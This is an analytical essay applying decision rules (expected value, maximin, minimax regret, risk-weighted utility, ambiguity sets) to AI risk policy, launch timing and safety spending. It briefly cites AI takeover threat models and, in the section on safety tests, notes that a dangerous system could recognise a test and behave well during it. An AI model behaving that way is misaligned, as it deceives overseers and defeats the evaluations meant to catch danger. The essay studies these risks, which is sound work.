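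These objections are weaker if the ceiling applies to one person's lifetime, as it does in Jones's model of consumption. A person can reasonably care less about their millionth year than their fiftieth, but it's harder to say why saving a million strangers matters less when a billion others are safe. Beckstead and Thomas, like MacAskill and Assadi, also doubt that suffering has such a limit. If only happiness had a ceiling, tiny probabilities of enormous suffering would still dominate a planner's decisions.

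### Ignoring tiny probabilities

Bradley Monton defends treating sufficiently small probabilities as zero, an idea he traces to a 1714 letter by the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli. Pascal would then give the mugger nothing, because he would ignore a chance of one in 10 quadrillion.

If we ignore outcomes whose probability falls below some threshold, our decisions depend on how finely we describe the outcomes. A 50% chance of ten happy years is far above any sensible threshold, but those years could go in countless slightly different ways, each with a probability far below it. Beckstead and Thomas avoid this problem with a version in which we ignore the very best and very worst ends of the whole distribution except to break ties. Both versions are still timid, since an enormous reward can count for almost nothing once its probability drops below the threshold.

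Small risks also add up. Someone who ignores risks below one in a million could ignore a one-in-two-million daily risk of death, even though it adds up to nearly 1% over 50 years. The philosopher Petra Kosonen has argued that people who discount small probabilities can be led through a series of trades that leaves them certainly worse off.

Monton replies that we only live once. Maximising expected value works well for someone who can repeat a gamble until the wins and losses average out, but nobody has time to repeat the mugger's bargain 10 quadrillion times. Wilkinson finds this plausible for choices about one's own life, but says that in ethics the results depend on many people's decisions, so the averaging can happen across all of them. This works for a one-in-a-million chance, since there would be about 8,000 wins if everyone now alive took the gamble once. At one in 10¹⁰⁰, there would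 almost certainly be no wins even if everyone who has ever lived took it once. Wilkinson then has to rely on his further suggestion that the universe may contain infinitely many people making such decisions.

### Uncertainty about the rest of the world

Christian Tarsney has proposed the less demanding rule of rejecting only stochastically dominated options. One option stochastically dominates another if, for every level of value, it has at least as good a chance of reaching that level, and for some level a better chance. Hardly anyone would choose a dominated option. At first, the rule seems too weak to compare saving one life for certain with a small chance of saving a million, because the first option has a better chance of saving at least one life and the second has a better chance of saving a million.

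But we are always uncertain about how much good there is elsewhere. Once we add this background to both options, the long shot can become better at every level. Suppose the value of the background has a peak in the middle, and its probability falls by a factor of e (about 2.7) for each further *b* lives' worth of value in either direction. A probability *p* of saving *V* lives then dominates saving a smaller number *v* for certain if

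*p*(1 − e^(−*V*/*b*)) ≥ 1 − e^(−*v*/*b*).

If *b* is a million lives, a one-in-5,000 chance of saving 10,000 people dominates saving one person. The rule agrees with expected value here, since the gamble saves two lives on average. But a one-in-a-billion chance never dominates saving one person, no matter how many lives are at stake, because the left side can't exceed *p*. Expected value therefore decides ordinary gambles, but taking the most extreme ones is optional.

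These gambles become optional at a probability of roughly *p* = *v*/*b*. If *v* is one life and *b*, our background uncertainty about the universe, is 10 quadrillion lives, that threshold is one in 10 quadrillion, so what we should do here still depends partly on distant galaxies. The result also requires the background uncertainty to have a fairly fat tail. If it followed a bell curve, no gamble of this kind would dominate.

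Making extreme gambles optional is close to the compromise in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*. It argues that a general ban on fanatical choices conflicts with very plausible principles, such as that any outcome could be better or worse. It suggests that people who dislike fanaticism should have incomplete preferences, so that they need not rank every sure good against every remote chance. That seems the most reasonable response to the devil's later offers, though it doesn't tell someone who has to answer him what to choose.

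### Whether AI is a case of tiny probabilities

Most published estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe are far higher than the one in 10 quadrillion in Pascal's mugging. Even the superforecasters' median for extinction was 0.38%. Taking a risk of that size seriously requires no more fanaticism than insuring a house.

However, the probability of a catastrophe differs from the probability that a particular action prevents it. Suppose $100 billion of well-chosen safety work would reduce the risk of extinction by one percentage point, and that each dollar contributes equally. A $5,000 donation then has a one in 2 billion chance of preventing extinction. Almost every donor would make no difference to whether humanity survives, even if the risk of extinction is 5%.

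With eight billion people alive, this donation saves an expected four lives. Wilkinson cites an estimate of $3,710 for each child's life saved by mosquito nets, so the same donation would save about 1.3 lives if spent on nets. On these invented figures, a donor could choose safety work without counting future generations at all. If the donor also counts the 10¹⁶ future lives in Bostrom's more modest calculation, the donation saves an expected five million. Counting future lives would justify the donation even if its chance of success were a million times smaller, but with a chance that small the argument starts to resemble the mugger's.

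A tiny chance of making a difference does not by itself make an action unreasonable. In *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities*, Kokotajlo (2018) argues that it is hard to reject the usual projects for protecting the long-term future because their chance of success is tiny without also rejecting seat belts, voting and safer nuclear reactors. One vote very rarely decides an election, but the result can affect millions of people. He also warns that it would be naive to put preventing extinction before everything else if the chance of preventing it were one in a quadrillion.

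In a related example from Kosonen, a million defence systems each have an independent one-in-a-million chance of deflecting an asteroid. If every operator ignores a chance that small, the asteroid hits. If they all fire, they have a 63% chance of stopping it, so it would be foolish to apply a probability threshold to each operator separately. A government that sets rules for all AI developers is more like the group than like one operator, so the problem of tiny probabilities affects it much less than it affects an individual donor.

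This reasoning applies only if there is a real joint effort that would probably help. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a stranger in a pub asks for a pint of beer, arguing that an everyday act has a minute chance of changing humanity's long-term future. If 10¹⁶ lives are at stake, even a one in 100 trillion chance of saving them is worth 100 lives, so buying the beer would seem more important than saving a child. But refusing to buy it might improve the future just as much.

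### When expected value has no stable sign

Both sides of the debate about AI can make claims like the stranger's. An accelerationist might say that a donation to an AI company has a one-in-10-billion chance of securing a future for 10¹⁶ people. An opponent might say that the same donation has a one-in-10-billion chance of destroying that future. Let *p*₊ be the first probability, *p*₋ the second and *V* the number of lives. The expected value is

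(*p*₊ − *p*₋) × *V*.

The donation saves an expected 100,000 lives if *p*₋ is 10% lower than *p*₊, and loses as many if *p*₋ is 10% higher. Nobody can estimate such probabilities to within 10%, and a larger *V* increases both the expected gain and the expected loss without helping anyone tell which is right. But if there is good evidence that a safety measure is ten times as likely to prevent a disaster as to cause one, its expected value will stay positive despite large errors in both estimates.

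If the stakes have no limit, the expected value may not exist. Suppose possible outcomes have values of −2, +4, −8, +16 and so on, with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on. They contribute −1, +1, −1 and +1 to the expected value, so the running total alternates between −1 and 0 without ever settling. Whether the gamble looks bad or neutral depends only on the last outcome the planner counted. If each contribution were slightly larger in magnitude than the one before, the total would alternate between negative and positive.

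Nordhaus's earthquake test can also help with decisions about AI. A planner can compare policies by their effects on the eight billion people now alive, then repeat the comparison with a long future on Earth added, and again with a civilisation among the stars, including both good and bad outcomes each time. If the same policy remains best, the planner can act on it without deciding how much the most remote possibilities matter. But if the preferred policy reverses whenever someone imagines a greater paradise or a greater disaster, the calculation does not support either policy.

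## Risk aversion, worst-case rules and unknown probabilities

Expected value requires probabilities, and it treats a possible gain as fully offsetting an equally likely loss of the same size. A planner who objects to either feature can use a different rule, and that can change which policy they choose. In the earlier example of three AI policies, accelerating was worth 100 if powerful AI proved controllable, −100 if it proved hard to control and 5 if AI stayed ordinary. In the same three cases, safeguards were worth 90, −40 and 4, and halting was worth 0, 0 and −5. When the cases had probabilities of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7 respectively, safeguards had the highest expected value.

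### Maximin and minimax regret

Under maximin, the planner picks the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcomes are −100 for accelerating, −40 for safeguards and −5 for halting, so the planner halts. The planner only needs to rank the outcomes, without knowing their probabilities or how much better one is than another. But because the planner considers only each policy's worst outcome, they would still halt if the chance of losing control were one in a billion, or if controllable AI were worth a trillion.

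Minimax regret also requires no probabilities, but it accounts for missed benefits. A policy's regret in a given state is how much worse it does than the best policy for that state.

| Policy | Regret if controllable | Regret if hard to control | Regret if ordinary | Largest regret |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Accelerate | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Safeguards | 10 | 40 | 1 | 40 |
| Halt | 100 | 0 | 10 | 100 |

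The planner chooses safeguards, which have the smallest maximum regret. Halting has the same maximum regret as accelerating, because a planner who halts gives up 100 if AI turns out to have been controllable.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* describes a dispute over whether maximin or minimax regret better captures precaution. In an example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, a lake seems to be dying, and adding iron acetate might save it but would do some harm to animals that drink there. The lake might also recover without treatment, or die even with it. The death of the lake counts as −12 and the harm to animals as −5. The worst outcome is −17 with treatment and −12 without it, so maximin favours doing nothing. The largest possible regret is 5 with treatment and 7 without it, so minimax regret favours treatment. Hansson prefers maximin because he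 thinks precaution means avoiding the worst case. Chisholm and Clarke prefer minimax regret because it gives some weight to benefits forgone.

Minimax regret has its own weakness, because adding an option that the planner rejects can change the choice among the others. Suppose someone proposes a fourth AI policy, an all-out sprint, worth 200 if AI is controllable, −300 if it is hard to control and 5 if it is ordinary. The planner rejects the sprint because its largest regret is 300. But the sprint's value of 200 if AI is controllable raises the regret of safeguards in that state to 110, while the largest regret of accelerating is still 100. The planner therefore switches from safeguards to accelerating.

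### Risk-weighted expected utility

The philosopher Lara Buchak developed a rule that keeps the probabilities but lets a planner give extra weight to bad outcomes. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, illustrates it with a birdwatcher who enjoys every new species equally. She can visit a reserve where she will certainly see 49 new species, or one where she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. The second has the higher expected value, 50 against 49, but choosing the first seems reasonable.

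Under Buchak's rule, the planner starts with the worst outcome, which is guaranteed as a minimum, and adds each possible improvement on it. A function *r* converts the probability of getting at least that improvement into a weight. For outcomes *u*₁ ≤ *u*₂ ≤ *u*₃ with probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃, the risk-weighted expected utility is

*u*₁ + *r*(*p*₂ + *p*₃)(*u*₂ − *u*₁) + *r*(*p*₃)(*u*₃ − *u*₂).

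If *r*(*p*) = *p*, this is ordinary expected value. If *r*(*p*) = *p*², the planner is averse to risk, and the three policies come out as follows:

- Accelerate: −100 + 0.9² × 105 + 0.2² × 95 = −11.2
- Safeguards: −40 + 0.9² × 44 + 0.2² × 86 = −0.9
- Halt: −5 + 0.3² × 5 = −4.6

Safeguards are still the best policy, but accelerating falls below halting because the weight on its worst result has risen from 0.1 to 0.19 and the weight on its best has fallen from 0.2 to 0.04. If the exponent in *r* rises above about 2.5, halting becomes the best policy. A birdwatcher that cautious would value an even chance of seeing 100 species or none no more than a guaranteed 17 or 18.

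This caution is separate from the diminishing value of wealth in Jones's models, since it applies even if each extra unit of wealth is worth the same. Someone who uses both risks counting one reason for caution twice.

### When precaution is justified

The precautionary principle has many versions. The 1992 Rio Declaration says only that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. The Wingspread statement of 1998 goes further and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes a possibly harmful activity.

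The philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to identify when a planner should go as far as maximin. Adapting conditions from John Rawls's theory of justice, he proposed four:

1. Nobody has reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
2. The decision-makers care little about gains beyond the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The options that maximin rejects could have unacceptable results.
4. The threats are realistic.

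Extinction clearly meets the third condition. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody can justify a probability for it, which would help to meet the first condition. Their scepticism could therefore support precaution, although they would dispute the fourth condition. The second condition is the hardest to meet. It nearly holds for wealth in the version of Jones's model where unlimited consumption makes life only a sixth better, but it plainly fails for someone who hopes to gain 1,400 years of life or who expects to die of a disease that AI might cure.

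Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, considers the same conditions for AI and other new technologies. Under Knightian uncertainty, people can list the possible outcomes but can't assign them probabilities. Critics of maximin often say that it assumes infinite risk aversion, since following it would mean refusing a 99.9999% chance of a wonderful life to avoid a tiny chance of a terrible one. Sunstein answers that this example relies on known probabilities, which people don't have under Knightian uncertainty.

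But he also thinks pure uncertainty is rare. Regulators can often put a risk within a range, such as 1% to 5%, and sometimes that is enough to make a decision. If a rule costs $100 million and its benefits lie between $150 million and $5 billion, it is worth adopting even if the benefits are at the low end. Published estimates of extinction risk from AI cover a far wider range, but few informed people think the probability could be anything at all, and maximin ignores what they do know.

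Sunstein suggests that a regulator who lacks probabilities can still ask how much worse the worst case is and how much it would cost to avoid it. Suppose one option could yield 10 or −5 and another 15 or −6. It would be foolish to give up the chance of 15 if the difference between −5 and −6 is trivial, but maximin becomes much more attractive if that difference is a matter of life and death. He concludes that strong protective measures are reasonable against a genuine catastrophe of unknown probability when it would be imprudent to wait and learn more. He also warns that eliminating the worst cases of AI would mean losing extraordinary gains in health, safety and wealth.

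*There is no core to precaution* objects that no single decision rule can capture what careful people do, and draws instead on the varied precautions used in navigation. Gardiner's conditions are still a useful checklist, but they can't settle a case where the size of the forgone gains is disputed.

### The worst cases of stopping

In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) argues that the strongest version of the principle is paralysing because every option, including doing nothing, creates some risk. A planner who must avoid anything that might be disastrous has no permissible option.

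The AI example avoided this problem only because halting was never worth less than −5. If we add a fourth state, in which an engineered pandemic breaks out that only powerful AI could contain, accelerating might be worth −10, safeguards −20 and halting −150. The worst outcomes would then be −100, −40 and −150, so maximin would favour safeguards instead of halting. This is true however unlikely the pandemic is, because maximin doesn't use probabilities. The decision therefore depends on which disasters someone thought to include. Gardiner's requirement that threats be realistic helps, but it reintroduces a rough judgement of probability.

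Following maximin can also exhaust a budget. Sunstein imagines a society that faces many possible catastrophes of unknown probability, along with other serious harms with known probabilities as high as 90%. If it spends all it can on preventing the catastrophes, it may have nothing left to prevent the harms that are very likely to occur.

### Sets of probabilities

A planner who has some idea of how likely an outcome is, but can't settle on a single probability, can use a set of probabilities. The usual argument for doing so comes from an experiment devised by Daniel Ellsberg. One urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever colour wins the prize. No single probability explains this, because anyone who thinks the chance of drawing red from the second urn is less than a half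 must think the chance of drawing black is more than a half, and so should prefer the second urn when black wins.

Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a rule in 1989 that does explain it. The planner calculates each option's expected value under every probability in the set, then chooses the option whose lowest expected value is highest. Maximin is the extreme case in which the set contains every possible probability.

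In the AI example, keep the chance of ordinary AI at 70% and let *q* be the chance of powerful AI that is hard to control. The expected values are then

- Accelerate: 33.5 − 200*q*
- Safeguards: 29.8 − 130*q*
- Halt: −3.5

If *q* could be anywhere from 2% to 25%, the lowest values are −16.5, −2.7 and −3.5, so the planner chooses safeguards. If *q* could be as high as 30%, the lowest value for safeguards drops to −9.2 and the planner halts. This small change at the pessimistic end of the range reverses the decision, even though nobody thinks that end is the most likely.

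*Equity and Aggregate Ambiguity* (2026) sets out a more flexible version, which gives weight α to the lowest expected value and 1 − α to the highest. Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule is the case where α is 1. With *q* between 2% and 25%, the planner accelerates if α is below about one seventh and otherwise chooses safeguards. An optimist, with a low α, and a pessimist, with a high α, can therefore choose differently even if they agree on the range of probabilities.

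People may be less averse to unknown probabilities than Ellsberg's experiment suggests. Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) found in *Ever since Ellsberg* that subjects' choices fitted expected utility as well with unknown probabilities as with known ones, although the fit varied greatly from person to person. These laboratory choices don't show how a government should treat a danger for which it has no data.

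### How risk aversion can favour extinction

Pettigrew shows that aversion to risk can be a reason to favour human extinction, because survival is itself a gamble, even though such aversion seems an obvious reason to prevent extinction. He compares two imaginary charities, one working to prevent extinction and the other working towards a painless end to humanity. Each can change the chance of extinction by one in 100,000. He measures value in years of extremely happy human life.

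| Future | Value | Probability without either charity |
|---|---:|---:|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 |
| Mediocre, or happy but shorter | 10¹¹ | about 99% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1% |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million |

The first charity has a far higher expected value. The happy future is a hundred times as likely as the miserable one, so a donation to prevent extinction adds about a billion happy years.

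Now let *r*(*p*) = *p*^1.5, a moderate level of caution at which an even chance of seeing 100 birds is worth the same as seeing about 35 for certain. The weight on the happy future falls from one in 100,000 to about one in 32 million. The weight on the miserable future rises from one in 10 million to about one in 6.7 million, almost five times the weight on the happy one. Survival now looks worse than extinction, and the second charity ranks above the first. The ranking reverses at an exponent of about 1.4.

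Pettigrew does not recommend donating to such a charity. He says he doesn't know what to conclude, and that many readers will think the result refutes one of his premises.

### Which premises to reject

Most of the reversal comes from neglecting the happy future, whose weight fell by a factor of more than 300, and little of it from the added weight on the miserable one. The result therefore depends on the happy future being extremely unlikely. If the odds between the two stay at 100 to 1 and the exponent at 1.5, but the happy future has a 10% chance and the miserable one 0.1%, their weights are about 3.2% and 0.15%, and preventing extinction is better again. At those odds, preventing extinction becomes the better option once the happy future is more likely than about one in 10,000. Many people who work on AI would put its probability well above that.

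The result also depends on the values assigned to the outcomes. Pettigrew assumes that misery can be as bad as happiness is good. If art, knowledge and friendship made the happy future three times as valuable, and nothing made the miserable one correspondingly worse, the result would reverse at an exponent of 1.5. At an exponent of 1.6, it would not reverse even if the happy future were eight times as valuable.

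Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, make a more practical objection. Someone who fears a long miserable future can work against its causes, such as permanent totalitarianism. However risk-averse they are, shifting probability from the miserable future to a happy or mediocre one is better than shifting the same amount to extinction. No one could bring about the quiet end that Pettigrew imagines, because voluntary extinction would require everyone to take part. The realistic alternatives, such as war or reckless AI development, would also make vast suffering more likely. This objection seems decisive as a guide to action, but it does not affect the ranking of the two outcomes.

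Pettigrew also has a stronger argument, meant to apply even to people who don't mind risk. He imagines eight roped climbers whose leader must choose, without consulting them, between a dangerous ascent and turning back. Five would prefer to climb and three would prefer to turn back. He thinks the leader should turn back, and infers that when a choice could harm others, we should give extra weight to the more cautious among them. On this view, since most people dislike risk, we should choose cautiously on behalf of future generations.

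Kowalczyk and Venkatesh think the leader has a simpler reason to turn back: people should not expose others to serious harm without their consent. This also explains why a surgeon may perform a risky but beneficial operation on a patient who has agreed to it, even without knowing how the patient feels about risk in general. If they are right, the example counts equally against imposing dangerous AI on people and imposing extinction on them.

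Future people raise a further difficulty because our choices affect who they will be and how they will feel about risk. Suppose that a child born to someone in their twenties would grow up cautious and have an even chance of a very happy or a very unhappy life. A child born in the parent's thirties would love risk but be certain to have a satisfactory life. Whichever child is born, that child's attitude to risk implies that the parent should have had the other one. In *Respect for others’ risk attitudes and the long-run future*, Mogensen also rejects the claim that respect for future people requires us to be cautious on their behalf.

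Another of Kowalczyk and Venkatesh's examples counts against risk-weighted utility itself. Civilisations everywhere have a 30% chance of all becoming dystopias, worth −100 per planet, and a 70% chance of all becoming utopias, worth 100. With *r*(*p*) = *p*², one planet's future scores −2, so a cautious planner would rather it were empty. If humanity waits before ending itself, it has an even chance of becoming able to prevent civilisation on a second planet too. But waiting scores −15.5 and immediate extinction scores −2, so the planner rejects waiting, even though it might prevent a gamble the planner considers worse than an empty planet. This happens because the possibility of an empty second planet takes more weight from utopia than from dystopia.

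### Cluelessness

All these rules assume that a planner knows at least roughly what each policy would do. Greaves's *Cluelessness* examines the worry that we never know this, because we can't foresee most of an action's consequences. Even helping someone across a road can change which people are born later, and so everything they and their descendants do. These effects don't fade, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel out. In a simple model where each of *n* independent effects is equally likely to be good or bad, the size of their total typically grows with the square root of *n*.

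Greaves argues that in such cases our ignorance shouldn't affect the decision. We have no more reason to think that helping will lead to a future tyrant than that not helping will, so the two possibilities cancel in expectation, and we can decide based on the foreseeable benefit.

In what Hilary Greaves calls complex cases, we have reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. *Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen 2019) discusses nets that protect children from malaria. Saving lives might raise the future population, or lower it if parents respond by having fewer children, and it is unclear which would be better in the long run. AI safety research can present the same problem. It may make a dangerous system easier to control, but it may also make the system more useful and so bring it to market sooner.

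Mogensen represents this kind of doubt with a set of probabilities and suggests the maximality rule, by which one option is better than another only if it has the higher expected value under every probability in the set. In the AI example, with *q* between 2% and 25%, safeguards beat halting at every value in that range. But accelerating beats safeguards when *q* is below about 5.3%, so the rule permits the planner to choose either of them but not to halt.

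The rule can be very permissive. Mogensen argues that under it, an impartial donor need not prefer malaria nets to a charity that grants wishes to sick children, although an average wish costs about $7,500 and saving a young child's life with nets costs about $4,500. The rule can even permit an option that isn't best under any probability in the set, as long as no single alternative is better under all of them.

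The alternative is to make a best estimate of the long-run effects and act on it. *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility* (Lewis, 2023) notes that Greaves calls this the "sceptical response" and allows that it may be correct, while Mogensen considers it naive. It at least gives the donor an answer. But if a few more hours of thought could easily change the sign of the estimate, the donor has a better case for more research than for a large and irreversible commitment.

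### Technology speed limits

A government may also be unsure how anyone will discover whether a technology is dangerous. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) look for the policy with the best worst-case guarantee in that situation. In their model, a technology is either good or bad for society, and a firm decides at each date how far to expand it but can't reverse any expansion. The firm can learn by expanding the technology, which may do harm, or by waiting, which delays any benefits. It knows at least as much as the regulator, but the regulator can't tell how much more the firm knows.

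The firm also has a stronger incentive to expand than society does. Suppose that expansion is worth 10 to society if the technology is good and −20 if it is bad, and that the two are equally likely. The expected value to society is −5. A firm that receives the whole gain but bears only a quarter of the harm has an expected gain of 2.5, so it expands.

The regulator could use taxes, fixed caps or more complicated rules. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that an adaptive speed limit gives the best guarantee. This limit caps how far the technology may expand by each date, and the regulator tightens or loosens it as public evidence arrives. The regulator sets the limit at the level it would choose if it controlled the technology directly.

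The proof first shows that if the firm knows only what the regulator knows, no policy can do better for society than direct control, so no policy can guarantee more than that. It then shows that the speed limit does at least as well as direct control whatever else the firm knows, because an eager firm stays below the cap only when it has learned something worrying or expects to learn more by waiting, and society benefits from that restraint. If the number of possible technology levels is finite, the speed limit is also the only policy that both offers this guarantee and never gives the regulator reason to abandon it later, so a firm can't gain by acting strategically in the hope that the rules will change.

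This is a much narrower use of worst-case reasoning than maximin. The regulator considers the worst case only for what the firm might know and want, and still needs its own probability that the technology is bad and estimate of the harm. Regulators who disagree about these will set different limits. The model has a single firm and a fully enforceable cap, so it doesn't cover a race between countries. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them. They think the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments looks premature in hindsight, because further scaling taught people a great deal without causing significant harm.

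They add that the same result holds if a bad technology can become good as safety research advances or new laws take effect.

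## What delay and safety spending can change

As well as probabilities and stakes, a planner with limited time and money has to consider influence, meaning how much their effort would change the outcome if a given future came about. The expected benefit of preparing for a scenario is roughly

*p* × *v* × Δ,

where *p* is the scenario's probability, *v* is the difference in value between its good and bad outcomes, and Δ is how far the effort raises the chance of the good one.

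### Where effort makes the most difference

Safety work usually raises the chance of success most when the outcome is in doubt. Suppose a safety programme multiplies the odds of success by 1.1. A 50% chance of success becomes 52.4%, a 1% chance becomes 1.1%, and a 99% chance becomes 99.1%. The increase from 50% is over 20 times as large as the increase from either 1% or 99%.

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) also directs effort away from the extremes. He estimates a 7% risk of an AI takeover under Plan A, the most demanding plan, and 75% under Plan E, where hardly anyone makes a dedicated effort. But he would aim most work at Plans C and D. Under Plan D, a small team inside an AI company has limited computing power for safety, so a few extra people or a sympathetic executive could matter a great deal.

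The same reasoning applies to arrival dates. Some people would plan mainly for an early arrival of powerful AI, even if they think it unlikely, because few others would have time to help. Suppose early arrival has a probability of 20%, and work done now would lower the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point in that case. If AI arrives later, the same work lowers the risk by only 0.2 points, because many others will have joined in. If the stakes are equal, the early case contributes 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 points and the late case 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, so the plan should focus on early arrival even though it is less likely. If the work would instead lower the later risk by 0.3 points, the late case contributes more, at 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24.

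*Planning for Extreme AI Risks* (Clymer, 2025) sets out a plan for an imaginary company, Magma, whose only goal is to prevent a takeover by AI or by a small group of people. The plan assumes that AI can automate AI research within three years. Clymer focuses on such fast scenarios partly because they arguably contain most of the near-term risk that anyone can address.

Clymer argues that until AI makes AI software research about three times as fast, Magma should develop its systems almost as quickly as it can and spend most of its safety budget on preparation. He reasons that early systems pose little extreme risk and that rivals would not slow down if Magma did. Magma should prioritize preparations that greatly improve safety for the resources they use, that other developers can also use, and that take a long time. These include warning the public, protecting models against theft, and getting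 ready to use AI for safety research. If AI made safety research ten times as fast, eight months would yield over six years of ordinary progress. Magma should slow down at some point after the threefold speed-up, and Clymer would prefer a long pause agreed with other developers.

A weakness of this plan is that the formula treats *p* as fixed, when a company that races to have influence over an early arrival makes an early arrival more likely. Clymer lists greater competitive pressure among the downsides of racing but judges it small at first. Whether that judgement is right depends on how many other companies reason the same way.

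### How long to wait

Suppose that launching a superintelligence carries a probability *x* of catastrophe, and that safety research lowers *x* at a proportional rate *k* each year. Waiting has its own danger, a yearly hazard *m* of losing the benefits in some other way. The chance that a launch after *t* years succeeds, and that someone is still there to benefit, is

e^(−*mt*) × (1 − *x*).

Waiting a little longer lowers the first factor at a proportional rate *m*. It raises the second at a rate of *kx*/(1 − *x*), because *x* falls by *kx* a year. The planner should therefore wait until the two rates are equal:

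*kx*/(1 − *x*) = *m*, or *x* = *m*/(*k* + *m*).

If the risk starts at *x*₀, this takes ln[*x*₀(*k* + *m*)/*m*]/*k* years. Bostrom credits Binder (2021) with a simple model of this trade-off between the one-off risk of a launch and the background risk humanity faces while it waits.

The hazard rate in the rule depends on the moral view. Someone who counts only existing people uses their death rate, which is 1/40 a year if they have 40 years left on average. Someone who counts all future generations uses the much smaller chance that civilisation ends, perhaps 0.1% a year. The table gives the best waiting time if launching today would carry a 50% chance of catastrophe. All these inputs are illustrative.

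| Yearly rate at which launch risk falls (*k*) | Wait if *m* is 1/40 | Wait if *m* is 0.1% |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.02 | none | 118 years |
| 0.05 | 8 years | 65 years |
| 0.2 | 7.5 years | 23 years |
| 1 | 3 years | 6 years |

When *k* is 0.2, launching immediately is a mistake on both views. An average person has a 50% chance of benefiting from a launch today, 74% from one in 7.5 years and 56% from one in 23 years. For civilisation, the chances are 50%, 88% and 97%. The moral disagreement is therefore about how long to delay, and it shrinks as safety research gets faster. When research is very slow, it is best to launch at once on one view and to wait for more than a century on the other.

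The figure of 1/40 overstates the harm of waiting. It implies that 22% of people now alive would die within ten years, whereas about 8% would at today's death rate. With that lower rate and *k* at 0.2, the rule gives a wait of about 13 years instead of 7.5, or slightly less than 13 after allowing for the population's ageing. A medical breakthrough would lengthen the wait further. Bostrom gives the example of a treatment expected to cut the rate of age-related decline by 90% within five years. Waiting 50 years for a safer launch would then do existing people no more harm than a wait of under ten years would now.

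Rivalry gives governments a reason to launch sooner. In this example, a government that cares only about its own survival, and fears a 1% yearly chance of being destroyed in a war, should launch after about 12 years, when the risk has fallen to 4.8%. Humanity as a whole would do better to wait until the risk fell to 0.5%.

### Bostrom's short pause

Bostrom's timing models count only existing people. In them, launching as soon as possible is usually best when the initial risk is low. At higher risks, the best delay is typically a few years, and it becomes long only when the risk is very high and safety research is slow. If the risk is extreme and research hardly reduces it, the best choice is never to launch.

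His later models separate the time before anyone can build the system from the time after. Before then, researchers can study only weaker systems. Afterward, they can examine the system itself under controlled conditions and use it in their work. He therefore expects weeks or months of very rapid progress, then about a year of fairly fast progress, and eventually a slowdown as researchers run out of tractable problems. A pause is most valuable while progress is rapid. Under a wide range of assumptions, the best pause lasts from a few months to a few years.

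Suppose the risk is 20% when the system is ready, and it falls at a proportional rate of 2 a year for three months, 0.5 for the next year and 0.1 after that. By the end of the 15 months, the risk is 7.4%. Under the waiting rule, the planner should wait exactly those 15 months if *m* is 1/40, but another 20 years if *m* is 0.1%. The short pause is therefore based on the interests of existing people, and readers who give weight to future generations can't simply adopt it.

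When Bostrom lets the planner choose both dates, the best plan is often to reach the capability sooner than otherwise and then pause. This conclusion depends heavily on the burst of safety progress, which MIRI's researchers would not expect. It also assumes that a company or government that has raced to reach the capability first will be willing and able to pause.

Using safety tests to decide when to launch can work better than any date fixed in advance. In another of Bostrom's models, the system's initial risk is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. A system with risk *r* fails each test with probability *r*. If we ignore the safety progress between tests, a single pass lowers the average estimated risk from 50% to about 20%, and a single failure raises it to about 80%. The planner can therefore launch early after repeated passes and keep working after repeated failures.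 The benefit disappears if decision-makers ignore bad results, as Bostrom notes, or if a dangerous system can recognise a test and behave well during it.

### What safety money buys

A society can lower risk by paying for more safety research as well as by delaying. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, begins with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of a year's output in response to a disease that killed roughly 0.3% of those at risk. If a life is valued at the usual $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than the annual US output of $85,000 per person.

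To turn this into a budget, Jones needs to know how well the money works. His baseline assumes a 1% extinction risk that arrives in ten years. Spending can remove at most half of it, and spending a whole year's output would remove half of that removable part. If society spends a share *s* of output for ten years, the remaining risk is

0.5% + 0.5% × 0.5^(10*s*).

Jones finds that the best level of safety spending is 15.8% of output every year, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. He then ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions about the size of the risk, the effectiveness of spending and the value of life. The best level averaged 8.1% across these simulations. Spending at least 1% a year was justified in 65% of them. Spending nothing was best in 33%, mostly because the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it. These results exclude future generations, and giving weight to a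 future population the size of today's raises the average to 18.4%.

Jones's baseline result is inconsistent with the value of life he starts from. Spending 15.8% of output a year for ten years costs about 1.6 years of output. It lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about 0.4 years of output at his figures. The model in this March 2025 draft appears to compare the benefit of ten years' spending with the cost of one. If we count all ten years and keep his other baseline assumptions, no spending is justified until the risk exceeds about 2.4%. At a risk of 5%, the median estimate among AI researchers in 2023, the best share of output to spend is about 8%. Jones's case for a large budget therefore depends on either a higher risk than his baseline or spending that reduces risk more than he assumes.

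The second condition is plausible. Jones assumes that the first billion dollars of safety spending is no more productive than his formula implies for vast sums, but a small field probably still has cheap, useful work to do.

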